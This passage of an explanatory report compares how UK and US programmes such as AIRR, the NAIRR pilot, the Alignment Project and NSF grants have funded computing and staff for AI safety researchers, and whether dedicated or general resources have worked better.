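| AIRR, first phase | £250 million | 414 university projects | GPU hours | No |
| NAIRR pilot | Largely lent resources | About 900 teams and educators | Computing, data, models and software | No |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | 60 | £50,000 to £1 million, with possible computing credits | Yes |
| Systemic Safety Grants | £8.5 million planned, £4 million in the first phase | 20 | Up to £200,000 | Yes |
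| Challenge Fund | Not stated | Not stated | £50,000 to £200,000, occasionally with computing | Yes |

The United States has also funded safety research directly through NSF, which announced $10.9 million for projects on automated systems with precise safety limits and rigorous testing, including one at the University of Wisconsin on learning safely in unpredictable conditions. These grants paid for research rather than computing, so recipients who needed a supercomputer would still have had to apply for access to one.

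The Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, has also let outside safety researchers use its GPU cluster. Researchers applying to a cluster like this don't have to argue that safety fits a national priority, because the cluster exists for safety work. But it depends on donors, who would have to keep paying to replace its chips.

### Whether general or dedicated resources have worked better

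Dedicated funding has probably been more useful per pound to most safety researchers than national computing resources. Most of their projects need people more than GPUs, and a single Alignment Project grant can pay for people, computing and access to models.

General resources are better suited to experiments that need a lot of computing. AIRR's largest award, worth about £2.8 million, is nearly three times the Alignment Project's biggest grant. At the same price per GPU hour, training one 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens would cost about £116,000, so comparing several such models would use up most dedicated grants. This research is affordable only on a large shared machine, which a £27 million safety fund could not build.

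The Isambard papers suggest that the two kinds of support work best together. A general programme owned the machine, and in Geodesic's case safety specialists decided who could use it. In the United States, safety researchers have instead competed with researchers in every other subject for computing time, and at least two teams have succeeded. Their papers don't show how many similar teams failed, so it is too early to conclude that the British method works better.

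Neither kind of support has been steady. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the 60 awards, it expected to open another round in the summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar programme as unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. AIRR's call for large projects closed in July. In early December 2026, a new British alignment group could therefore apply for neither an Alignment Project grant nor a large AIRR award. It could use Gateway, wait for AISI's next grants, or ask AISI directly for time on Isambard.
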